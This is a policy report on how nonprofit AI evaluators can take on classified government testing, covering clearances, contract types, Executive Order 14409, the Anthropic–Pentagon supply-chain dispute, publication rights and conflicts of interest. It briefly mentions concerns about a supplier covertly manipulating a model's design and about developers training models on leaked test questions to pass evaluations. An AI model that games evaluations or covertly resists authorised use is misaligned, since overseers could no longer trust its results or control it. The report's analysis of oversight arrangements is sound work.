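Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a hostile group keeps failing at one step in making a nerve agent, and wants to find out whether an AI model could help with that step. An outside chemist who isn't allowed to know which step it is can only test all of them. The agency therefore needs an instrument that lets it share the secret. It will also want to use the results as it likes, for example to warn an ally or plan an operation, without first asking the chemist's employer.

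### How an outside body gains access to secrets

An organisation can get access to classified information only if a federal agency, or a contractor that already has access, sponsors it. The sponsor must show that the organisation needs the information to carry out or bid for a contract or other agreement. The government then vets the organisation and its people. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does this for the Pentagon and most civilian agencies, while the energy department and the intelligence agencies have their own arrangements.

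A facility clearance means the government trusts the organisation with classified information up to a given level, such as Secret or Top Secret. The organisation must be American, and its chief executive and security officer must be US citizens with personal clearances at that level. Other directors can remain uncleared if the board formally excludes them from access. Some clearances cover only work at a government site or another cleared contractor's site, so the organisation does not always need a vault.

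Employees can see classified information only if they have a personal clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a need to know that particular information. Normally only citizens qualify for a clearance. A foreign researcher may occasionally receive a limited authorisation, but it does not cover Top Secret information.

The organisation must also disclose any foreign ownership, control or influence on a standard form, which covers directors and executives who are not US citizens, foreign debts and foreign income. It must report foreign income if 5% or more of its revenue comes from one foreign source, or 30% from foreign sources altogether. Such ties do not automatically rule out a clearance. Officials may accept a board resolution that keeps a foreign investor away from classified information, or insist on adding cleared American outsiders to the board. The organisation gets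 no clearance until the two sides agree on a remedy.

Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A small nonprofit might wait less because it would have fewer investors and customers to check. But an 18-month wait would outlast the first year of NIST's agreements for chemical and biological tests.

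### What the rules mean for a small nonprofit

A ten-person nonprofit might have an income of $2 million, two foreign researchers, a Canadian on its board and a $150,000 grant from a foundation in London. The grant is 7.5% of its income, so the nonprofit would have to report it, along with the director. Both problems look manageable, since the board could exclude the director from classified matters and the foundation presumably has no say in the work. A large anonymous gift might be harder to manage, because the nonprofit could not tell officials where the money came from.

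The nonprofit's foreign researchers are a bigger difficulty. If they write its best tests, their cleared colleagues may not be able to tell them why the agency wants a question changed.

The government does not charge for the vetting, but the nonprofit has to pay someone to run the security programme, train the staff and report changes. If that takes half the time of an employee who costs $150,000 a year, the nonprofit spends $75,000 a year, or about 23% of the value of SecureBio's order from NIST.

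An agency in a hurry will prefer a bidder that already has a facility clearance, but a bidder cannot get one without a sponsor. A subcontract is probably the easiest way to get a sponsor, because a cleared main contractor can act as one. A nonprofit could also lend the agency an employee under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The agency would clear her as an individual, so the nonprofit would not need a facility clearance, but she could not share classified information with her colleagues there.

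Some nonprofits can avoid needing clearances by splitting the work with cleared officials. The nonprofit writes unclassified questions, and the officials run them on a secure system and add secret questions of their own. The nonprofit might then never learn how the models scored, which would make it hard to improve the questions.

### Which instruments can carry secret work

The industrial security rules cover grants, licences and other agreements as well as procurement contracts, so the law rules out few instruments. The procedure is clearest for ordinary contracts, where the agency attaches a standard form that states the level of secrecy, where the work may take place and how the contractor must protect classified information. An OT does not automatically contain the FAR's security clause, so the parties have to write equivalent terms into the agreement. A grant can in principle involve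 classified information, but agencies mostly use grants for research that the recipient will publish.

An MOU is a poor basis for a clearance because the agency would have to argue that a document with no firm commitments creates a real need for access. A CRADA is stronger because it is authorised by statute and often gives the partner a place in a federal laboratory. However, signing one does not guarantee access to classified work, as article 4.6 of the NIST consortium's template shows.

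The instrument also affects whether the government can classify the results. Under the executive order on classification, officials may generally classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. This plainly includes test results that an agency has paid a contractor to produce, but generally not questions that a nonprofit wrote earlier with donors' money. Stricter rules apply to information about nuclear weapons. Before it signs an agreement, a nonprofit would be wise to attach a list of what it already owns.

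### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the government's main instruction on secret testing of AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. NIST has only a consulting role.

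The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

The order defines no role for outside evaluators. Its closest provisions are a phrase about sharing assessments with developers and "researchers as appropriate", and an instruction to check whether existing grant programmes could support AI tools that find software flaws. A safety organisation might benefit from either, but neither gives it a part in testing the models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't make clear which organisations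 should do technical work such as benchmarking. The order also relies on existing appropriations, so an agency that wanted to hire an outsider would have to find the money in its current budget.

The timetable is a further obstacle for newcomers. If a developer gives NSA a model for 30 days, NSA cannot expect to clear a nonprofit and get its help in that time. The nonprofit would need its clearance, and probably its contract, before the model arrived.

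The secrecy affects developers too. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objects that most of the developers' staff lack security clearances, so the people who build the models may not know how the government judges those models.

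Three days after the order, the president signed a related memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs national-security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. That should increase demand for testing, some of which outsiders with clearances could do.

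### What has happened since June

The White House finished its AI framework on time but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, though the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not find out: which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect UK AISI, which depends on American developers for early access. An American safety organisation has a more basic problem, because it cannot offer NSA a test that fills a gap without knowing what NSA already tests.

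The administration had meanwhile acted against particular models. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration also made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites both cases as proof that the order had in practice created compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, also calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

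Both cases came before the framework was finished, and the order disclaims any licensing power, so they are better evidence of how far the administration will go than of what the order requires. Still, they suggest that a government test result can now delay a release, so the quality of the tests matters more than it did under the 2024 agreements.

No outside evaluator appears to have announced that it is taking part in the NSA process, though a cleared contractor might be helping without saying so. Liu's proposal to use existing FFRDCs would create a formal outside check. The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would at least let a safety organisation find out whether it could become one.

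### Classified testing through CAISSI

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide a separate route to testing in classified environments. NIST drafted them to be flexible enough for a rapid response to new developments in AI. Evaluators from other agencies regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

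CAISI's stated task is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it probably manages the relationship with the developer while cleared experts from other agencies do much of the classified work. This is a sensible use of an unpaid agreement, because the developer lends a model and the government supplies the classified information, which the developer's staff may not need to see.

An outside evaluator is in a different position because it contributes knowledge, some of which is useful only if the evaluator understands the secret problem. NIST's announcement mentions only government evaluators. A nonprofit with its own CRADA would still need the developer's permission to use the model and a clearance to see the classified results. OpenMined's software might eventually help, but NIST has not announced a classified use for it.

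### May the outside party limit the government's use?

The discussion so far has covered what the government may show an outsider. The Pentagon and Anthropic have spent the past year fighting over whether an outside supplier may limit how the government uses its product.

According to the California court's order, the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national-security customers, since March 2025. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The ban was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

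In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

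Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon replied that the law and the government should set the limits on military action, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call in real time if they wanted an exception to a ban. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on it.

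Both sides have a point. A commander cannot telephone a supplier for permission in the middle of an attack. A fixed ban that everyone knows in advance is easier to plan around, because the Pentagon can buy a different model for that task. But switching models becomes harder once many of its systems rely on the same one.

### The government's response and the rulings

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The government later conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors. The Pentagon made formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

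The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. At a hearing in July, according to Lawfare, the government cited its distrust of the company and its concern about undisclosed guardrails in the models. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the law targets covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close", which Lin thought was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

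The federal appeals court in Washington considered 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, and refused in April to suspend the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

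On 25 September the same two judges upheld the designation over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

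On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the petition, which Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case.

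### What carries over to a nonprofit

The two courts agree on little, but Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers. A nonprofit that insists on limiting how its work is used can therefore lose the contract and have no grounds for a legal complaint. It also has less bargaining power than Anthropic. At a meeting in February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but still told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers.

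A nonprofit evaluator that uses Claude to grade the answers in a Pentagon test would presumably have to replace it, and the new scores might not be comparable with the old ones. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule covers contracts for AI services. A written report on a model's weaknesses probably isn't an AI service, but a licence for automated testing software might be.

The fear of sabotage applies less to safety organisations, because they seldom supply the model that the military operates. They mostly supply test questions, data and reports, so a dispute would more likely be about data rights. Suppose a biosecurity group writes 500 questions to test whether models know how to make a virus more dangerous. An agency could use the same questions to train its own model to answer them, and the group would have little basis for objecting under the FAR's usual data clause.

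Defence contracts offer a middle position, called government purpose rights, for data that both sides paid to develop. For a period, usually five years, the government can use the data for its own purposes but cannot release it for commercial use. That would keep the questions from developers who want to train on them, but it would not prevent military use, which is a government purpose. A group that wants to ban military use would need to negotiate an OT or persuade a contracting officer to depart from the standard terms.

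The nonprofit could also keep the test questions on its own computers and give the agency only the scores. An agency that never receives the questions cannot reuse them, whereas the Pentagon could ignore Anthropic's policy in practice because it had the model. But this works only if the tests are unclassified or the nonprofit has its own secure system. An agency may also reasonably refuse to rely on a score it cannot check.

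A nonprofit that hopes for an exception process should put it in writing. Michael's complaint about real-time telephone calls shows that an offer of flexibility can look like a demand for control. A short list of fixed limits, with a named official who can settle doubtful cases before an operation starts, would be harder to misread.

### A separate affiliate

A nonprofit that wants to do classified work without reorganising itself can set up a separate affiliate. The affiliate has its own American board, cleared staff and bank account, while the original nonprofit keeps its foreign researchers and donors.

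The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, has an affiliate that may serve this purpose, the Frontier Security Institute. *For AI Researchers*, a page from a preview version of the institute's website, calls the institute an "independently governed affiliate" of the centre. The institute offers to test advanced models in scenarios that matter to national-security officials, to explain research findings in terms that commanders and procurement staff can act on, and to host private meetings between developers and the government. The page does not mention a facility clearance or a government contract, so the institute is an example of the structure but not evidence that it succeeds in winning secret work.

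Officials look at who controls an organisation, so a new legal name would not satisfy the clearance rules by itself. If the original nonprofit appoints the affiliate's directors, it must normally either get a clearance too or formally give up access to the affiliate's classified information. The nonprofit's foreign ties could also count against the affiliate, especially if the nonprofit provides most of the affiliate's funding. Independent governance should help with this, and independent funding would help more.

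Separation may not protect the affiliate from a political quarrel either. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic also covered the products of its subsidiaries and affiliates. A defence secretary angered by a nonprofit's public campaign might not care that a separate affiliate had signed the contract.

An affiliate also needs its own accounts, insurance and management. The expense could be worthwhile for an organisation that expects several years of classified work. A five-person group with one unusual skill would probably do better as a subcontractor.

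### Ranking the instruments

The ranking below puts first the instruments that give the government the most freedom to do secret work and to use the results.

| Rank | Instrument | Room for secret work | Government's freedom to use the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FFRDC | Existing defence centres already have cleared staff and secure sites | Wide, because the centre works for its sponsor |
| 2 | Procurement contract, including orders under a BOA | Established clearance process and standard security terms | Unlimited rights in most new data by default |
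| 3 | OT | Possible, but the parties must write the security terms | Depends on the negotiation |
| 4 | CRADA | Possible, often in a federal laboratory, but without pay | Good for joint results, weaker for what the partner brings |
| 5 | Cooperative agreement | Possible but unusual | A licence, while the recipient usually owns and publishes the work |
| 6 | Grant | Possible but a poor fit, since the agency stays out of the work | The same licence, with less influence over what the recipient produces |
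| 7 | MOU | Weak basis for a clearance | Only what the parties agree in a separate binding document |

The contract ranks slightly above the OT here, but only because its default terms favour the government, whereas under an OT a partner can bargain for limits on use. An agency that negotiates well can get everything from an OT that it would from a contract. A no-cost contract can contain the same security terms as a paid one, but few nonprofits could afford to run a security programme with no income from the work.

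An FFRDC is the first choice only if it already exists. An agency with an urgent question could not wait for a new one to be set up and would do better to place an order with a cleared contractor.

The MOU ranks low even though CAISI's unpaid agreements with developers allow classified testing. In those agreements, the government uses its own cleared evaluators and needs only the model from the developer. An agency that wants a nonprofit's chemist to work with classified information has to clear the chemist, and usually her employer, under an instrument that can support the clearance.

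## Whether a nonprofit can stay independent

A nonprofit that takes on classified work accepts that it cannot talk about it. In unclassified work, independence is less clear-cut because it can mean freedom to publish, freedom from financial pressure, or freedom from clients with a stake in the result. An organisation can have one of these without the others. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has never accepted money from AI companies. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

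### Publishing under a government agreement

The FAR's usual data clause, 52.227-14, gives researchers fairly broad rights. A contractor may publish the data it first produces under the contract unless the law forbids it, the data carry someone else's restrictive markings, or the contract expressly provides otherwise. It can also claim copyright in articles for academic journals without permission. For most other works, it needs the contracting officer's permission to claim copyright, though not to publish.

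The clause for "special works", 52.227-17, reverses the default by barring the contractor from releasing anything it produces without written permission. Agencies are supposed to use it for material meant for internal use, or when they have a specific need to limit distribution, which could apply to a set of questions about nerve agents. The two clauses have similar titles, so a nonprofit should check the number before it signs. If the nonprofit sells tests as a commercial service, the order may contain neither clause. The standard commercial terms contain little about publication, so the nonprofit would be wise to add a sentence on it.

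Defence contracts can be much stricter. A standard Pentagon clause, 252.204-7000, bars contractors from releasing unclassified information about any part of the contract, or any related programme, without the contracting officer's written approval. A blog post about how the nonprofit designed an unclassified test would need approval. The contractor must ask at least ten business days before the planned release, but the clause sets no deadline for the officer to answer.

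The clause has an exception for fundamental research, which comes from National Security Decision Directive 189, issued by President Reagan in 1985. The directive defines this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If the government wants to keep such research secret, it should classify it. Otherwise, it may restrict publication only where a statute provides for that. To use the exception, the nonprofit and the agency must agree the scope of the project, the project must involve no protected defence information, and the contracting officer must determine in writing that it is fundamental research. A study of how published models respond to public questions could plausibly qualify, but a test of the Pentagon's own email assistant probably would not. The nonprofit has more leverage to request this determination before it signs the contract.

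Grant recipients can normally publish without asking permission, unless the award adds a special term. Staff at an FFRDC have less freedom. Researchers at the Pentagon's FFRDCs must usually submit reports for security and policy review before public release, and the sponsor may restrict a report to internal use. Members of NIST's consortium are unpaid but must wait for NIST to publish first, which is a stricter rule than in an ordinary paid contract.

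### Publishing under a developer's terms

Evaluators often need a developer's permission as well as an agency's, and developers' terms changed considerably in the autumn of 2026. METR staff reviewed Anthropic's August risk report under the older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto publication or redact any part of the review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the company's review. But they had seen only the risk report itself, so Anthropic had little of its own confidential evidence to protect.

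On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its safety information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine the information and publish reasoned conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can still redact non-public information.

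METR's November report, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, was an early test of these terms. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know they are taking much of the argument on trust, which is useful, but outside scientists still cannot check the reasoning.

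OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company also published principles for outside assessors that month, in which it asks for time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

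Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions of the group's access in unusual detail. Starting in early December, its staff get six weeks of access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may not publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI approves the staff, sees the report in advance, and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can state publicly whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will also send the unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with some authority over the company will see the full findings.

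Apollo Research has six people embedded at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work essential to the pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's other terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

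Critics told NPR that this falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

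| Arrangement | What the outside body may publish | Who can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian contract, usual data clause | Data it first produces under the contract | The agency, if the contract expressly provides |
| Civilian contract, special works clause | Only what the agency permits | The contracting officer |
| Defence contract with the disclosure clause | Public information and agreed fundamental research | The contracting officer, for everything else |
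| Grant | Normally all its own results | The agency, through a special term |
| Defence FFRDC | Reports that pass review | The sponsor and the department's reviewers |
| METR at Anthropic | Its conclusions, and the fact of any redactions | Anthropic, by redacting non-public information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Findings on released models, and the effect of any restrictions | OpenAI, through redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models |
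| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports, and the effect of any redactions | OpenAI, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

An ordinary civilian contract leaves an evaluator freer than any of the developers' terms do, though the developers also show evaluators much more sensitive material. The developers' terms are better in one respect, because none of the standard government clauses expressly lets a contractor tell readers that an agency has withheld part of its findings. Agencies could easily copy the developers on this point. A nonprofit could ask for the right to state, in any public report, that officials removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it.

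Some delay before publication is reasonable under any instrument. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance warning of serious flaws where this is likely to reduce harm, while keeping Transluce's freedom to publish research. It treats a security hole with a known technical fix differently from a troubling pattern of behaviour, because an attacker could exploit the hole immediately. If a nonprofit attaches a policy like this to its government contract, the agency has less reason to insist on a general veto over publication.

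### How an agency can stop paying

Most federal contracts allow the government to terminate for convenience, meaning that it can end the contract if it decides that doing so is in its interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. Under the standard commercial terms, the contractor receives a share of the price for the work already done, plus reasonable charges that result from the termination. If a nonprofit has completed 40% of a $300,000 order, it would receive $120,000 and perhaps the cost of cancelling a laboratory booking. It would not receive the remaining $180,000, even if it had hired a biologist because it expected that money. Courts will intervene if officials acted in bad faith, but contractors can rarely prove that.

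Grants used to be safer. Agencies could always end a grant if the recipient broke its terms, but more recently government-wide guidance has also let them include a term allowing termination when an award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". In spring 2025 the National Science Foundation ended more than a thousand grants, many because they no longer matched its priorities.

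President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, on 7 August 2025. It directs the White House budget office to revise its guidance so that all discretionary grants permit termination for convenience, including when an award no longer advances agency priorities or the national interest. It also requires senior political appointees to review new funding announcements and awards, and makes scientific peer review advisory. A grant for AI safety research could therefore lose its funding because a new appointee considers the subject unimportant. An older award may have better terms, so recipients should check their award document before assuming the new rule applies.

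### Where a nonprofit could sue

The courts have made it harder to get a cancelled grant back. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, an August 2025 emergency order on the mass termination of medical research grants, five Supreme Court justices thought that challenges to the terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles money claims against the government. A different majority left in place a federal district court's ruling against the policy behind the terminations. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was the only member of both majorities. A nonprofit may therefore need one lawsuit for the money and another for the policy. The claims court cannot normally order an agency to restore a grant, and some of its judges have doubted whether every grant is the kind of contract they can hear claims about. If the two cases took 250 hours of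 a lawyer's time at $600 an hour, they would cost $150,000, half of a $300,000 grant.

Free speech claims have done better. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Harvard by cutting off more than $2 billion in research funding. She kept the First Amendment claims but sent some of the others to the claims court. The government appealed that December. The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to end a contract because of the contractor's speech, even if it could end the contract for no reason. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic rests on a similar principle.

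These cases help a nonprofit most when officials put their motives in writing. If an agency declines to place another order without saying why, the nonprofit has very little to sue over, and a basic ordering agreement doesn't oblige the agency to place one.

### Certifications and the False Claims Act

Federal money can also bring a legal risk that continues after the project ends. Executive Order 14173, signed in January 2025, directs agencies to require every contractor and grant recipient to certify that it runs no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes that violate federal anti-discrimination law. Each must also agree that its compliance with that law is "material" to the government's decision to pay.

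The word "material" comes from the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly make false statements to obtain federal money. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. If a court treated the whole of a $331,800 order (the size of SecureBio's from NIST) as a loss, the damages could reach $995,400 before penalties. The Act covers reckless disregard of the truth but not honest mistakes.

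As written, the certification requires only that nonprofits obey existing law. Critics object that officials have not said clearly which programmes they consider illegal, so a cautious nonprofit may drop a lawful fellowship for under-represented researchers to avoid a dispute. In February 2026 a federal appeals court in Virginia set aside an injunction against parts of the order. The court thought a challenge to the certification as written was unlikely to succeed, because nobody has a right to break anti-discrimination law. The ruling still allows challenges to how officials apply the certification. Before signing, a small group should ask a lawyer to review its programmes and keep the written advice, which would help show that it did not act recklessly.

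### Conditions on what a nonprofit says elsewhere

The main constitutional limit on funding conditions comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded work against HIV and AIDS abroad on two conditions. Recipients could not spend the money on promoting the legalisation of prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several nonprofits challenged the second condition because they feared it would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help and force them to censor privately funded discussions.

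The Supreme Court struck that condition down by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that Congress can choose which activities to fund and can stop recipients from spending its money on anything else, but held that it cannot use the money to control speech outside the funded programme. The policy requirement controlled such speech because an organisation cannot hold one belief when it spends federal money and the opposite belief when it spends its own.

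Suppose an agency gives a safety nonprofit $300,000 to write biology tests. The agency can require the nonprofit to spend all of the money on those tests, and can refuse to pay for a report criticising the agency's AI policy. Under the 2013 decision, it could not require the nonprofit to declare support for that policy, or forbid it to publish the report with donors' money.

Real conditions may be harder to classify. Roberts conceded that the line "is hardly clear", partly because the government can describe a programme broadly enough to include almost any condition. An agency might argue that public confidence in American AI is part of a testing programme, so its evaluators should not undermine that confidence. A court would probably be sceptical, but the nonprofit would have to pay for the case.

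In 2020, in a second decision in the same dispute, the Court held that foreign affiliates of American nonprofits have no First Amendment rights of their own when they operate abroad. An American safety organisation therefore could not assume that a legally separate office in London has the same protection.

### Lobbying with separate money

A nonprofit can usually take federal money and lobby, but it can't pay for the lobbying with that money. Under the cost rules for grants and for most contracts that reimburse expenses, it may not charge the government for trying to influence legislation or elections. The Byrd Amendment also forbids using federal money to lobby officials or Congress for a particular contract or grant. Recipients of larger awards must certify that they have not done this and disclose certain lobbying they paid for with other money.

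The cost rules make an exception for technical and factual information that a legislator asks for in a documented request. This exception can cover testimony like that of Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, who spoke to the Senate about misaligned AI in 2026, but urging the same senators to vote for a bill would be lobbying.

A nonprofit usually sets up a separate account for each federal award and another for unrestricted donations. If its policy director earns $150,000 a year and spends 30% of her time lobbying, $45,000 of her salary must come from donations. At an overhead rate of 15%, another $6,750 for her desk, computer and share of the rent should too. She would also have to keep detailed time logs, which the grant rules waive only if the nonprofit has a clean record and the employee spends a quarter or less of her paid hours on lobbying in a given month. A fixed-price contract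 involves less bookkeeping, because the nonprofit can generally keep any surplus and spend it as it chooses.

Tax law separately limits lobbying, even by charities that take no federal money. An American charity can choose to have its lobbying capped by a formula based on its annual spending. A charity that spends $2 million a year could spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying, with no more than a quarter of that going to appeals to the general public. Charities may not support or oppose candidates for public office at all.

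A charity that wants to lobby more can create a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which does not cap lobbying. This arrangement is lawful and common. But a 501(c)(4) organisation that lobbies cannot receive federal grants, so the charity would have to hold any grant and make sure none of the money reached the sister organisation.

### When a client is also the subject

The FAR's rules on organisational conflicts of interest apply to nonprofits as well as companies. They refer to a contractor's "other activities or relationships", which is broad enough to cover unpaid ones. An evaluator that receives free access to a developer's model may therefore have a conflict even if the developer has never paid it.

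GAO and the courts generally sort organisational conflicts of interest into three types. A contractor has impaired objectivity if it must judge its own work or that of someone it depends on. It has unequal access to information if one job gives it non-public information that helps it win another. It can set biased ground rules if it helps write the specification for a contract that it or an affiliate may later bid for.

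Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $400,000 a year to look for biological risks in its models. An agency then offers the evaluator $150,000 to test the developer's latest model. A harsh report could cost the evaluator more than the agency is paying, so its objectivity is in doubt however honest its staff are. The evaluator may also see the agency's unpublished test questions. If those reached the developer, even by accident, the developer could train its model to pass.

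The contracting officer should look for such conflicts as early as possible and deal with any significant ones before awarding the contract. The simplest remedy is to give the job to another supplier, which is easier if the agency has several under one agreement, as NIST does for chemical and biological tests. The officer can also require separate teams or have a second evaluator check the results. Separate teams are plausible in a large consultancy but unlikely to work in a ten-person nonprofit with one virologist. If no remedy works and the agency still needs that contractor, a senior official can waive the rule in writing.

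SecureBio already faces this question, because it has had an order from NIST and Anthropic now names it as one of its evaluators. The roles are compatible if NIST wants general test questions and assigns someone else to judge Anthropic's models, but they would be much harder to reconcile if NIST asked SecureBio to decide whether an Anthropic model was safe to release. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has mishandled either role, but NIST should know about both before it places another order.

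More evaluators will soon be in this position. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the audits. If the six companies hire most of the experienced groups, agencies will have trouble finding one without a conflict of interest. The proposed evaluation clearinghouse would address this by assigning auditors itself, but agencies cannot wait for Congress to create it.

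Developers have begun to write conflict rules. Anthropic believes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in its protocols. Goodfire's situation shows why such rules are useful. The main audience for its assessment is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

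### What the organisations promise

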